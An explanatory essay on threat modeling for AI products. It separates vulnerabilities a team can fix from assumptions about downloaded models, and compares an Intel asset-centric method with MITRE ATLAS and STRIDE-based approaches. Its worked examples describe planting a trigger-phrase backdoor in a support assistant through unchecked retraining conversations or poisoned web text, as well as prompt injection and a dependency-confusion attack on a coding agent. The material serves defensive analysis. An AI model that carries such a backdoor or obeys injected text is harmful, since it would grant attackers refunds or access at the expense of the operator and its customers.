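# Vulnerabilities in Product Scope and Security Assumptions about Consumed Assets in AI Threat Analysis

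## Product scope, consumed assets and the two kinds of finding

Threat modeling means examining a system, usually before it goes into use, to work out how someone could harm it and what to do about that. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) gives the four questions that the security writer Adam Shostack uses to define the practice: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? According to Tufts University, the written result, called a threat model, typically contains a description of the system, the possible threats, the actions against them, a way of checking the work, and a list of assumptions that the team can challenge later. Published methods give little guidance on how to write that list. When a product contains AI, a good part of the analysis can depend on the list, because so much of the product comes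 from elsewhere.

The vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. An *asset* is anything that needs protection. Some assets, such as customers' records, are valuable in themselves, while others, such as the key to an encrypted file, matter because they protect something else. An *adversary*, or attacker, is anyone who might do harm. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a design mistake, a programming error or a default password that nobody changed. van Oorschot (2021), in *Computer Security and the Internet*, illustrates the terms with a house where only family members may carry things out. The television is an asset, and the unlocked back door is a vulnerability. A stranger who enters through that door and takes the television has carried out an attack.

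Harm to an asset is usually a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads the asset without authorization, integrity when someone alters it without authorization, and availability when authorized users cannot access it. Analysts look for these failures especially at *trust boundaries*, where data or commands pass from a part of the system that the team trusts less to a part that it trusts more, such as the point where a stranger's message enters a company's server.

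### What a team builds and what it consumes

Training a capable model from nothing is very expensive, so few companies do it. *Threat Modeling for AI*, an Intel paper by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), describes products developed entirely "from scratch" as increasingly rare. Developers instead build around ready-made datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries.

Suppose a furniture retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns. Its engineers download a language model from a public repository, train it a little more on the retailer's old support tickets, write code that looks up a customer's order and adds it to the prompt, and put a chat window on the website. The tickets, the extra training, the look-up code and the chat window are within *product scope* because the team builds or runs them and can inspect and change them.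 The downloaded model is a *consumed asset*. Its *producer* gathered the text, ran the training and uploaded the result. The engineers have a file of several billion numbers and whatever the producer chose to publish about it. They can run the model and test its answers, but they cannot observe its original training.

Ordinary software also has dependencies. *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, has analysts list the items outside an application's code that may pose a threat to it. An engineer can often find a bug in a software library by reading its source. But a model's behaviour comes from parameters that nobody wrote by hand, and an ordinary product team cannot work out that behaviour by reading them.

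How much companies know about their AI suppliers is hard to measure. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisations had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The workshop's survey had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, all interested enough in the subject to attend, so the figure cannot represent companies in general. The report is more useful on how organisations obtain AI. They may build it in-house, assemble open-source components, deploy a pre-trained model or call a model hosted by another company, and many combine these approaches. Product scope differs with each arrangement. It also depends on whose product is being analysed. For the producer of the retailer's model, scope includes the training run but not the retailer's chat window.

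### Vulnerabilities and security assumptions

Suppose the retailer's analysis identifies two concerns. The order look-up relies on a customer number sent by the browser, so a customer who changes the number can read another customer's order. The model's producer also trained it on text from the open web, where someone may have planted passages that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears.

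The look-up flaw is an *in-scope vulnerability*. An engineer can find it, reproduce it on a test server, fix it and show that the fix works. If two engineers disagree about whether it exists, they can settle the question by entering a different customer number.

If an attacker planted the text, it happened on machines the team has never seen. Testing helps only so far, because a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally until the trigger phrase appears. The team can still make a *security assumption*, which states how far it supposes an attacker got, and give *grounds* for it, such as a record of where the training data came from or the producer's reputation.

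Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe both worries as *capabilities*. A capability is a specific degree of reading, writing or blocking that an attacker has over an asset, and their scheme has nine degrees and eight types of asset. For example, an outsider can read order records, and an outsider could add to the training data. The Intel paper distinguishes the two by where the capability comes from. Expressing both in the same form is useful because an attack may need one of each. An attacker who plants a phrase in the training data must also be able to send that phrase to the model, which a public chat window allows.

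Vulnerabilities and assumptions are still worth recording separately. An engineer can close a vulnerability, but an assumption stays open for as long as the product uses the asset, and news about the asset's producer can overturn it even if the product hasn't changed. Van Oorschot makes a related distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy". If a bank goes bankrupt after ten years, the people who kept money there trusted it, but it was not trustworthy. Similarly, the retailer trusts the downloaded model from the day the assistant goes live, whatever the threat model contains, while the grounds for the assumption bear on whether the model is trustworthy.

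### Two opposite meanings of "assumption"

Many people who do threat modeling would read "security assumption" in the opposite sense. Microsoft's book on its Security Development Lifecycle, the company's procedure for building secure software, uses the term for the guarantees that a team expects from its external dependencies. The analyst accepts such an assumption as true in order to leave something out of the analysis. For example, assuming that nobody has tampered with the model excludes every attack that begins with a tampered model. Trust assumptions in requirements engineering are of the same kind, as are the assumptions in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products.

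In the Intel method, which its designers call asset-centric, the assumption describes what the attacker could have done, and this determines which attacks go on the list. An example is "Someone could have added text to the training data, but could not have altered the finished model file."

Both meanings occur in RFC 3552, a 2003 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the Internet. In the passage quoted in the IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, RFC 3552 assumes that the computers at the two ends of a connection have not been compromised. This guarantee spared protocol designers a class of threats that RFC 3552 describes as extraordinarily difficult to handle. The passage also assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between the two computers, a capability that designers had to address.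 RFC 3552's definition of a threat model leans towards capabilities. *definitions?* (2019), a message to an Internet Architecture Board mailing list, quotes it as "the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to be able to deploy".

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "threat model", which has two uses. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* separates the question "What's your threat model?", which is about requirements, from "Have you threat modeled that component?", which is about analysing a design. Someone answering the requirements question will naturally talk about what attackers can do, while someone analysing a design is more likely to want a few things settled before continuing.

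From here on, "security assumption" always means the most that the team supposes an attacker could have done to a consumed asset outside product scope. The word for the other meaning is "guarantee".

Assuming an attacker capability is similar to assuming a guarantee, because any upper limit on an attacker contains a guarantee. A team that assumes an attacker can add some text "and no more" is guaranteeing that the attacker can do nothing else. If the limit is too low, the analysis misses a real threat, just as it would under a false guarantee. If it is too high, the team builds defences it does not need. In practice, though, a guarantee excludes a threat until somebody objects, whereas an assumed capability includes it until somebody gives a reason to lower the limit.

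### Cases on the boundary

Some findings that involve a consumed asset are still vulnerabilities in the product. For example, some model file formats can carry program code along with the model's numbers, and loading such a file runs the code. A security assumption covers whether the file the retailer downloads contains hostile code. But the retailer's engineers wrote the program that opens the file, and they could have required a format that holds only numbers or opened the file on an isolated machine. A loader that runs any code in the file is therefore an in-scope vulnerability, even if the file turns out to be harmless.

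The retailer is also responsible if the assistant's reply goes straight into a web page or triggers a refund without being checked. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends validating outputs before data leaves the system, giving the model the least access it needs, and requiring human approval for risky or irreversible actions. These controls are designed for a model that will sometimes misunderstand what people want. A team that has them needs to assume less about the model's producer, because a bad answer can do less damage.

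Assets also differ in whether they change over time. A downloaded model is a fixed file, and a team that records its cryptographic fingerprint can confirm a year later that it is still running the same one. This holds only while the team controls the download. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre point out that automated build systems commonly pull components from public registries, often with automatic updates. A script that always fetches the newest version can therefore change which model the team is running.

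If the retailer had rented access to a hosted model instead, only the model's answers would enter product scope, not the model itself. The provider could replace the model the day after the analysis ended, so an assumption about it has to cover what an attacker could do in the future as well as what one could have done already. Customers' messages would also go to the provider, and their confidentiality would depend on systems that the retailer does not run. The service could also go down. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has designers ask what happens to a system if the components it relies on become unavailable, and a retailer using a hosted model would need to answer that from the first day.

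Susceptibility to malicious prompts is the hardest case to classify. A language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text in a single stream, and it can follow hostile text in that stream as an instruction. Developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which Microsoft says makes this manipulation easier. The retailer's model was susceptible before anyone downloaded it, but the retailer's own code determines which text enters the prompt (customers' messages, delivery notes, perhaps reviews by strangers) and what actions a reply can trigger. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary.

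So the finding has a part on each side, but the consumed part fits the definition of a security assumption badly. The weakness is a property of the model, not the result of an attack while its producer had it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues handle this with a general rule that anyone who can change a model's input can influence its output. In their worked example, a system that answers questions from company documents, they list the risk of prompt injection through insufficient guardrails among the vulnerabilities of the implementation. That seems sensible, because although the team may be unable to train the weakness away, it can restrict how hostile text reaches the model and limit the consequences if some gets through.

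### Assuming the worst

In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell teams to assume that attackers have compromised both the data they train on and the organisation that provides it. Writing before today's language-model products, they judged poisoned data to be the greatest security threat in machine learning, because standard ways of detecting it were lacking and so much training relied on uncurated public data. In one of their examples, a company collects oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker breaks into the site and changes the data at will, and the company gets no warning that its model is being trained on false figures. Until the break-in, the company could reasonably have trusted the data because of the site's good reputation.

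Their review questions follow from that starting point. They ask how the team would know if someone had tampered with the data, whether the provider has a way to report a compromise to its customers, and whether the team can go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain. They also ask about third-party models and hosted machine-learning services, where a malicious provider could plant a hidden bypass in a customer's model.

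Marshall and colleagues place training-data stores, and the systems that host them, within the "scope" of threat modeling, meaning what the analysis has to cover. Product scope, by contrast, is what the team can inspect and change. A supplier's database may therefore belong in the analysis but lie outside product scope.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues concede that a lack of visibility seems to call for pessimistic assumptions about consumed assets, but argue that a team can justify narrower ones. Narrower assumptions help a team prioritize. If every consumed asset counts as wholly compromised, every attack that needs only such an asset is in scope for every product, and the analysis gives little help in deciding what to fix first. However, a team with a launch date has an incentive to accept its supplier's reputation as sufficient justification for narrowing them.

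The two positions can be combined if the pessimistic one is the default. The team starts by assuming that the attacker fully controls the consumed asset, and assumes less control only as far as a stated reason justifies. Marshall and colleagues' questions about detection and recovery are still worth asking after the team has assumed less control, since the oil-futures company would have needed the answers when its trusted source was broken into.

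## How asset-centric threat modeling records both kinds

A team that starts by assuming the worst about a consumed asset, then relaxes that assumption where it has reason to, needs a way to record how far it has relaxed it. A note such as "we mostly trust the model" does not help a colleague decide which attacks to defend against. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues provide a notation for this and a procedure that uses it. They first published the method in May 2025 and revised it that July, adding a set of standard asset types and a second worked example.

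In the first of two phases, the team combines the capabilities from in-scope vulnerabilities and from security assumptions in a single list, the *adversary footprint*. In the second, the team compares the footprint with a collection of known attacks, each described as a list of the capabilities it needs. If the footprint includes all of those capabilities, the attack is in scope and the team looks for ways to stop it or limit the damage.

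### Assets and capabilities

The same eight asset types apply to every product. Hyperparameters, the last type in the table, are the settings people choose for a training run, as opposed to the numbers the model learns during it.

| Asset type | Examples in the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message, the retailer's instructions, the order that the look-up code adds |
| Outputs | Replies, error messages, requests to issue a refund |
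| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, the sources behind a reply |
| Datasets | Old support tickets, the text on which the producer trained the base model |
| Model parameters | The numbers in the downloaded model, and in the retailer's adjusted version |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The accuracy the assistant must reach before launch |
| Validation or monitoring results | Test scores, weekly counts of wrong answers |
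| Hyperparameters | The learning rate, the rule for choosing which tickets to train on |

Test results are worth protecting because an attacker who reads them learns which inputs the model handles badly and can start with those.

The capabilities are more specific than reading and writing. Someone who can *read* a dataset sees its entries, while someone who can only *indirectly inspect* it must infer them from the behaviour of a model trained on it. This is sometimes possible because models memorize part of their training data. To *write* is to change existing content, either permanently, as when someone edits a stored file, or temporarily, as when an attacker induces an error in a chip while the model is running. *Make limited changes* is a weaker form of control. To *contribute* is to add new entries without seeing or altering the existing ones.

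Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues present contributing as a kind of access that arises with AI. An ordinary web form also lets strangers add entries to a database, but a new entry in a training set can change how the model treats everyone else. An analyst who recorded only "loss of integrity" would put contributing in the same class as rewriting the whole dataset, although far more people are able to contribute.

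A stronger capability includes the weaker ones. Someone who can write to a dataset can also read it and add to it, so they can carry out any attack that needs only a contribution. The reverse does not hold, since a stranger who posts a page that a crawler later collects has contributed to a dataset without being able to read it.

An attacker often controls only part of an asset. A customer can type anything into the retailer's chat window and so fully controls the message. But the model's input also includes the retailer's instructions and the order details, so the customer can make only limited changes to the input as a whole. Similarly, the owner of a website controls every word on it but has a much weaker capability over a dataset that includes a million other sites. The name of the weaker capability does not indicate how much of the asset the attacker controls, though an attack's success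 may depend on it.

Shostack + Friends' *Assets, Again*, from Adam Shostack's company blog, objects to starting threat modeling with assets because people use the word for three different things: what they want to protect, what attackers want, and stepping stones to either. Shostack would rather begin with "what are we working on?" and leave infrastructure to the people who run it. A fixed list of eight asset types removes some of the confusion over the word, but leaving things to the people who run them is harder with a consumed model. The retailer can ask its own operations team for a threat model of the servers, but the model's producer may never share one, so leaving the model to its producer would amount to accepting a guarantee.

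### Building the footprint

The team builds the footprint by examining the product stage by stage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe three stages: collecting and assembling data, training, and deployment. The retailer did not build the base model, but it still goes through all three stages because it assembles its own tickets, trains on them and runs the resulting model.

At each stage, the team lists the assets within product scope and works out where an attacker could reach them. For each of these points, it records the capability a successful attack would give the attacker. Different attackers may get different results, since an employee with a password starts with more access to the data than a stranger on the Internet. Much of this work reuses security analysis the team would do anyway, but stating the effect on an AI asset is new.

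The team then lists the assets it consumes at that stage. For each one, the team records its security assumptions, with reasons for trusting or distrusting the asset, in the same footprint and the same form. The two halves of the work are independent, so different people can do them at the same time.

Using one form for everything also lets specialists contribute without learning each other's fields. A hardware engineer may find that a fault in a chip would let someone "perform transient writes to model weights, during inference". The engineer can enter this in the footprint without knowing which attacks on AI it makes possible, and a colleague who knows those attacks but nothing about chips can then identify them.

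Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues write that producers could describe their own side of the boundary in the same terms. For example, a cloud company could state which capabilities its customers' attackers will not gain over a stored model, without opening its systems to inspection. The customer would still have to decide whether to believe the statement.

### Grounds for a narrower assumption

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept three grounds for assuming that an attacker had less than full control: provenance, the producer's reputation, and properties of the asset itself.

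They want provenance to cover an asset's whole life, from creation to deployment. They cite a proposal for such a record, *Atlas* (2025) by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of attacks of the same name. In this scheme, the company that trains or hosts a model installs software that issues an attestation for each step in the model's history. An attestation is a statement that others can check cryptographically. Each one includes a digital fingerprint of the attestations for that step's inputs, so someone checking the finished model can follow the links back to the data preparation, or pay a verifier to do it. The scheme depends on the producer's cooperation because the software has to run on the producer's machines.

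A producer's reputation is some evidence of how well it protects its systems. A team might trust the infrastructure of a large AI company more than that of an anonymous account on a public model repository. For the asset's own properties, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a widely used pre-trained model that academic and industry researchers have studied. They think a team can more easily justify trusting the testing of such a model.

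Each of these grounds narrows some capabilities more than others. If the retailer worries that someone swapped the model file after training, a complete provenance record is good evidence against this, and breaking into a large company is harder than uploading a bad file under an invented name. The same two grounds are much weaker if the worry is that someone posted poisoned text on the open web. The record would show that the producer trained on a collection of web pages, but the poisoned page would be in that collection, and a reputable company's crawler downloads the same public pages as anyone else's. Wide use helps expose faults that appear in ordinary conversations, but such conversations are unlikely to contain a secret trigger.

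It makes sense to attach a ground to each capability rather than to the asset as a whole, because the retailer might have a good reason to believe that no one could write to the model file but no reason to rule out someone contributing to the training data.

### Breaking an attack into requirements

The other half of the comparison is a collection of attacks. An analyst breaks each attack down into its *attack requirements*, the minimum capability an attacker needs over each asset for the attack to work. These requirements don't depend on any particular product, so an analyst can work them out once and share them with other teams.

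Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate the breakdown on a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input activates. In their example, a company uses an image classifier to screen advertisements for racist or extremist content. An attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images labelled "benign", and the classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless images. The attacker then adds the same pattern to an extremist advertisement, which passes the filter and reaches the public.

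The attack has two parts, and both must succeed. The attacker must get the pattern into the training data to create the backdoor, and must buy advertising space from the company to reach it. The second part fails if the company won't sell the space or the attacker can't afford it.

The attacker could get the pattern into the training data in at least four ways:

- alter images in a public dataset that the company later downloads
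- break into the company's own systems and alter images during collection or in storage
- compromise a software library that modifies images on their way into training, so that the pattern appears only while the model is learning
- send new images into a pipeline that gathers training data.

The first three involve changing other people's data. For the last, the attacker needs access only to their own images, so "contribute" is the minimum requirement for the training data. For the inputs, the minimum is the ability to make limited changes, enough to include the trigger.

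An error in the minimum carries over to every product. If the analyst had written "write" instead of "contribute", a team whose training data anyone could add to but no one could edit would wrongly conclude that backdoors were not a threat.

Let V be the set of capabilities that come from the product's own vulnerabilities, A the set that come from security assumptions, and R the set of an attack's requirements. The attack is in scope if, for every requirement in R, some capability in V or A is at least as strong. If an attack fails this test, the team records which requirement was unmet. If that requirement is write access to the model file, a reader can see that the attack was excluded only because of what the team assumed about the producer.

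Under the rule, repairing a vulnerability takes an attack out of scope only if that vulnerability was the sole source of a capability the attack needed. If an assumption supplies the same capability, the attack stays in scope.

### A backdoor in the support assistant

Suppose the retailer retrains its assistant every month on recent conversations with customers, which a script collects and nobody checks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that collecting inputs for possible retraining is increasingly common.

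The relevant part of the retailer's footprint looks like this.

| Asset | Attacker's capability | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-ticket dataset | Contribute | The retraining script accepts unchecked conversations | In-scope vulnerability |
| Base model's training data | Contribute | The producer collected text from the open web | Security assumption |
| Base model's parameters | Read, but not write | Anyone can download the file; its fingerprint matches the one a well-known producer published | Security assumption |
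| Inputs | Make limited changes | The chat window is open to the public | In scope, by design |

The last row belongs in the footprint because an attacker can use the chat window and the retailer could restrict it. It is not a flaw in the usual sense, since the retailer built the window for strangers to type in.

An attacker who wants undeserved refunds could exploit the retraining script. The attacker opens several accounts, buys things, and requests refunds that the shop owes, using the same odd phrase in each request. The script copies these conversations into the training set, and the next version of the assistant may learn to associate the phrase with approved refunds. The attacker then uses the phrase in a claim that the shop should refuse.

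The team compares this footprint with the requirements for a backdoor and finds "contribute" over training data twice and "make limited changes" over inputs once, so the attack is in scope. The obvious fix is to stop feeding unchecked conversations into training. An engineer can do that in an afternoon, and it removes the first row of the table.

But the second row still supplies "contribute". Someone may have planted web pages containing a phrase they chose before the producer collected its text, and they can still send that phrase through the chat window. When the team runs the comparison again, the backdoor is still in scope. A threat model that listed only the retailer's own flaws would have shown the problem as solved.

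The team would need experiments to find out whether a backdoor in the base model would survive the retailer's extra training. Until then, it can try to justify a narrower assumption about the producer's data, perhaps because the producer published a convincing account of how it filters web text. It could limit the chat window to logged-in customers, though this would do little against an attacker willing to open an account. Or it can accept that the model may have a backdoor and make the backdoor less useful.

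Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend considering this last option because retraining a model is expensive and complicated. They suggest comparing the model's output with that of a second model or a non-AI source, such as the laser sensor in a self-driving car. For the retailer, the equivalent would be ordinary code that checks a refund against the order record before issuing it. A second language model would be a weaker check if its producer had trained it on the same web pages as the first.

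### Comparison with MITRE ATLAS

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, an American non-profit that also maintains a widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from reconnaissance to the final damage. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. The guide suggests that teams go through the catalogue tactic by tactic and consider what an attacker could do with the access their system exposes.

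Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this a top-down approach because the analyst begins with an attack and looks for places in the product where each step could happen. They object that, to place every step, the analyst needs to see into every system involved in making and running the AI, which is impossible for a consumed model. They also object that the analyst has to re-examine the product for every new attack.

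The second complaint has become more pressing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that one project helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. A company with ten products and a catalogue of 101 techniques would need 1,010 separate judgements to check every technique against every product, and 45 new techniques would add another 450. With the asset-centric method, the company would build ten footprints and break down each of the 101 techniques once, and the 45 new techniques would add 45 breakdowns. This comparison favours the asset-centric method, since a technique is often only one step of an attack and some of the matching would still need thought. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not report how much time their method saves.

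The complaint about visibility is less convincing as a criticism of what ATLAS contains, because ATLAS has entries on the kind of attack that worries the retailer. They also appear in D3FEND, another MITRE knowledge base. D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers attackers who get into a system through its hardware, data, AI software or model. Its *Model* entry describes a victim who downloads a model from an outside source and tunes it on a smaller private dataset, as the retailer did. Its *Data* entry adds a route that the retailer might have overlooked. If the retailer hired an outside firm to label its tickets, an attacker could poison the data by changing the labels. The general supply chain entry also notes that the attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to complete the attack, which in the backdoor example would be the chat window.

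So a team using ATLAS would find the threat but would then have to decide whether it applies to a model whose history the team cannot see. Each capability in the footprint is an answer to this kind of question, and ATLAS has no standard way to record it.

Analysts can also use ATLAS without seeing into a producer's systems by examining only what they have. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) adapts ATLAS tactics to a single model file and some limited tests of the running model. It includes checks for dangerous file formats, altered files, differences in how the model splits up text, and backdoor triggers. It leaves out the rest of the product, including connected tools and unsafe handling of the model's output, so the retailer would learn something about the file it downloaded but nothing about its own retraining script.

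Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using the two approaches together. ATLAS is a good source of attacks to break down, and its case studies describe how real attackers combined their steps. If MITRE published minimum requirements with each technique, teams could automate much of the matching. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were building such a knowledge base when they revised their paper.

### Earlier asset-based methods

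*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) had already organised AI threat modeling around assets. It extended STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the extended version, STRIDE-AI, a team lists what each asset is supposed to do and how it could fail to do it. The team then works out which security property each failure would violate, and uses that to identify one or more STRIDE threats.

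The method was tried on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Sensors send readings to a logging card, which signs them, and the energy company adds labels before passing the data to a separate platform for training. An attacker might tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or changing the labels on real ones. The signatures let the analyst rule out injected readings, but they didn't protect the labels, which the company added after signing.

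This is very close to the reasoning behind a footprint. In the Intel vocabulary, the signatures are a reason to rule out "contribute" while leaving some ability to change what is there. The main difference is in what the team writes down. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that much of the attack surface may be beyond the reach of the organisation using the AI, and that the failures a team lists reflect its assumptions about attackers. But the team lists only the failure, so the entry "tampering with training data" is the same whether the team found a vulnerability in its own server or is merely unsure about a supplier's.

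von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, went further in automating the work. In their tool, ThreatFinderAI, the user draws the system with symbols for 72 kinds of asset. The tool looks these up in a database that combines several catalogues, including ATLAS, and proposes threats and countermeasures. Users should draw the collection of training data even for a pre-trained model, so that the diagram covers the whole attack surface.

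Drawing the producer's systems reminds the team that they exist but gives it no information about them. In one of the paper's examples, a law firm was considering a hosted language model for writing objection letters, and its main goal was to keep customer data confidential. The analyst filtered out every threat from the development stage because the firm's customer data would not be used in training. This was reasonable for that goal, but it meant the analyst never considered what someone might have done to the model before the firm used it.

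von der Assen and colleagues did test their tool on people, which is rare in this literature. Four experts first modelled a healthcare data platform and found 44 threats. Seven participants without security expertise then used the tool on the same platform. Four of them identified all the threats that the experts considered relevant, and one of the four was a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the tool's database held 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts', and the participants were choosing from its suggestions. The experiment shows that a good catalogue helps beginners. It has little bearing on whether beginners, or anyone else, can judge how far an attacker got inside a company they cannot see.

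### Ranks instead of probabilities

The method from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues lets a team rank its security assumptions, although they say it lets the team "quantify" them. "Write" is stronger than "contribute", but neither has a number attached, and an assumption that someone could have contributed to a dataset may describe a near certainty or a remote possibility.

In the worked example, suppose the retailer puts the chance of a successful attack at 50% through its retraining script and 2% through the web text. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two routes as independent. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.98), or 51%. Closing the script reduces it to 2%, but the matching procedure returns "in scope" both before and after, so a team that read only the verdict might decide that the repair was pointless.

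The older methods produce numbers, but not very reliable ones. Mauri and Damiani score threats with DREAD, in which an analyst rates factors such as the damage and the number of people affected. They concede that the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and use them only for a quick first assessment. With ThreatFinderAI, an expert estimates the lowest and highest plausible loss and number of incidents, and the tool then runs 100,000 random simulations. For the law firm, the expert estimated up to five incidents of lost customers in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. The tool's "pessimistic" total was about 2.67 million francs, more than the 2.5 million that five incidents would cost at the top of the range. Von der Assen and colleagues say nobody can prove such estimates correct because data on AI risks is lacking.

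Leaving out probabilities is defensible because a team knows so little about most producers. A made-up 2% would look more precise than the reasoning behind it. But the team still needs a way to tell likely routes from unlikely ones, and has to find one elsewhere.

### Gaps in the matching

The procedure as printed checks an attack's requirements one at a time and accepts any capability in the footprint that satisfies each, without checking whether one attacker holds all the required capabilities. Suppose only an outside labelling firm can add to a hospital system's training data, and only the hospital's doctors can send inputs to the system. Neither can carry out the whole backdoor attack without the other's help, but the procedure puts it in scope just as it would for a public chat window.

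Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell analysts to keep different attackers' capabilities separate and expect the second phase to use that distinction, so the omission seems to be in the printed steps rather than in the idea. A team can correct it by running the comparison once for each attacker and once for each pair that could plausibly cooperate. Without the correction, the procedure errs on the side of caution, since it adds attacks to the list and never removes any. It also errs this way by ignoring timing, since it counts contributions that arrive after the last training run, which are harmless.

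The procedure could also miss a real attack because it assumes an attacker must meet every requirement on a single list. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include adding to the training data among the requirements for a backdoor. But an attacker who can write directly to a model's parameters may be able to install a backdoor without touching the training data. A team that trusts the data but worries about a tampered model file would find that requirement unmet, so it needs a separate entry for backdoors installed through the parameters.

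The printed steps also save only the asset and the capability in the footprint. The accompanying diagram shows vulnerabilities and assumptions under separate headings, and the procedure includes documenting the team's reasons, but the saved entry doesn't link a capability to its source. Anyone who implements the method should store the source as well. Without it, the retailer could not tell which "contribute" capability an engineer can remove and which depends on an outside company.

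The eight asset types are not a settled standard either. *From Models to Services* (2026), which analyses hosted models, uses six classes of its own. These include the model's behaviour, meaning the policies it should follow when it refuses requests or ranks instructions, and service resources, such as computing time and billing. Someone who floods the retailer's assistant with long questions to run up its bill is attacking service resources, which have no obvious place in the Intel list. Teams can share requirements only if they agree on the list of assets.

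### The two case studies

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to two systems. One, Enterprise RAG, answers questions about company documents by finding relevant passages and giving them to a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. They list its assets and consider whether an attacker could read, write to, or contribute to the database of searchable passages. They identify potential weaknesses in the gateway that handles requests, the filter that screens prompts, and the access controls on the database. They conclude that the filter deserves the most attention because a cleverly worded prompt might get past it.

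The system contains at least three models: one that converts text into a searchable form, one that ranks the search results and one that writes the answers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't state what an attacker might have done before any of these models arrived, or give a reason to assume less than full control. They list the ability to bypass the prompt filter as one requirement for a successful attack. This describes the attack's success more than a degree of access to an asset, and it is hard to see how a program could compare it with other capabilities.

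The second system is an agent that writes, compiles and debugs Rust programs. The main example is a *dependency confusion* attack. The attacker publishes a malicious package on a public registry under the same name as one of the company's internal packages. The attacker then gets the agent to add that name to a project without specifying the private registry, and the build tool downloads the malicious version. The analysis usefully shows how a prompt, a project file and a build command combine into one attack. But the text lists four requirements, and the summary table omits one of them, influence over the code-writing model. If every requirement must be met, this omission can change the verdict.

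The agent relies on a model pre-trained on existing Rust code. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not state whether outsiders could have contributed to that code, although such an assumption, with a reason, would have fit naturally here. They consider how someone might manipulate the model with prompts, and list controls such as scanning its output. Their general diagram of the method includes a few sample assumptions with justifications, but neither case study includes any.

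They also report no trial in which another team used the method. They designed it, chose both systems and did both analyses themselves, and they did not compare the results with a list of threats from an independent group or from ATLAS. A useful trial would give several teams the same downloaded model and the same public information about its producer, to see whether they wrote down the same capabilities.

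## How analysts and developers make assumptions in practice

Neither case study in the Intel paper records both an assumption about a consumed model and a reason for it. Researchers have studied what people assume in practice by collecting the assumptions that analysts wrote down and asking engineers how they decide which models to trust.

### What analysts write down

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) classified 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one product, an online service that generates and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students made 91 of the models and experts made five. Both groups applied STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six types of threat, to each element in a diagram of the system.

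The students already knew the service from a software architecture project and had attended a lecture on STRIDE. The exercise was on paper, lasted two and a half hours and covered only four of STRIDE's six kinds of threat. Each participant handed in a list of threats and a separate sheet of assumptions. In a questionnaire afterwards, 85% of the students said they found it difficult to specify assumptions.

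Van Landuyt and Joosen then worked out how each assumption affected the analysis.

| Effect of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded a threat | 58% | 74% |
| Explained why a threat was included | 24% | 18% |
| Changed a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Could not be determined | 2% | 5% |

Most of the assumptions were guarantees. A typical one is "Encryption keys are stored safely", which rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key. Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to attackers, explicitly or implicitly. One of them was "Attacker can use vulnerabilities/backdoors to get access to internal data flows". Most of these participants would have to change how they write assumptions to use the asset-centric method, in which analysts state attacker capabilities.

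The exercise itself probably encouraged analysts to exclude threats. STRIDE generates a long list of possible threats, and analysts who are running out of time can shorten it quickly by making an assumption. Van Landuyt and Joosen accept that the time limit may have had this effect, but argue that analysts in industry are short of time too.

Many of the assumptions concerned things that the company could have looked up. About 40% described a security feature, such as "passwords are encrypted", that participants had to assume was there because they had only a diagram. A team with access to the code could check, and would find either a working control or an in-scope vulnerability. If a real threat model lists "passwords are encrypted" beside "nobody tampered with the base model", a reader can't tell which of the two an engineer could quickly check.

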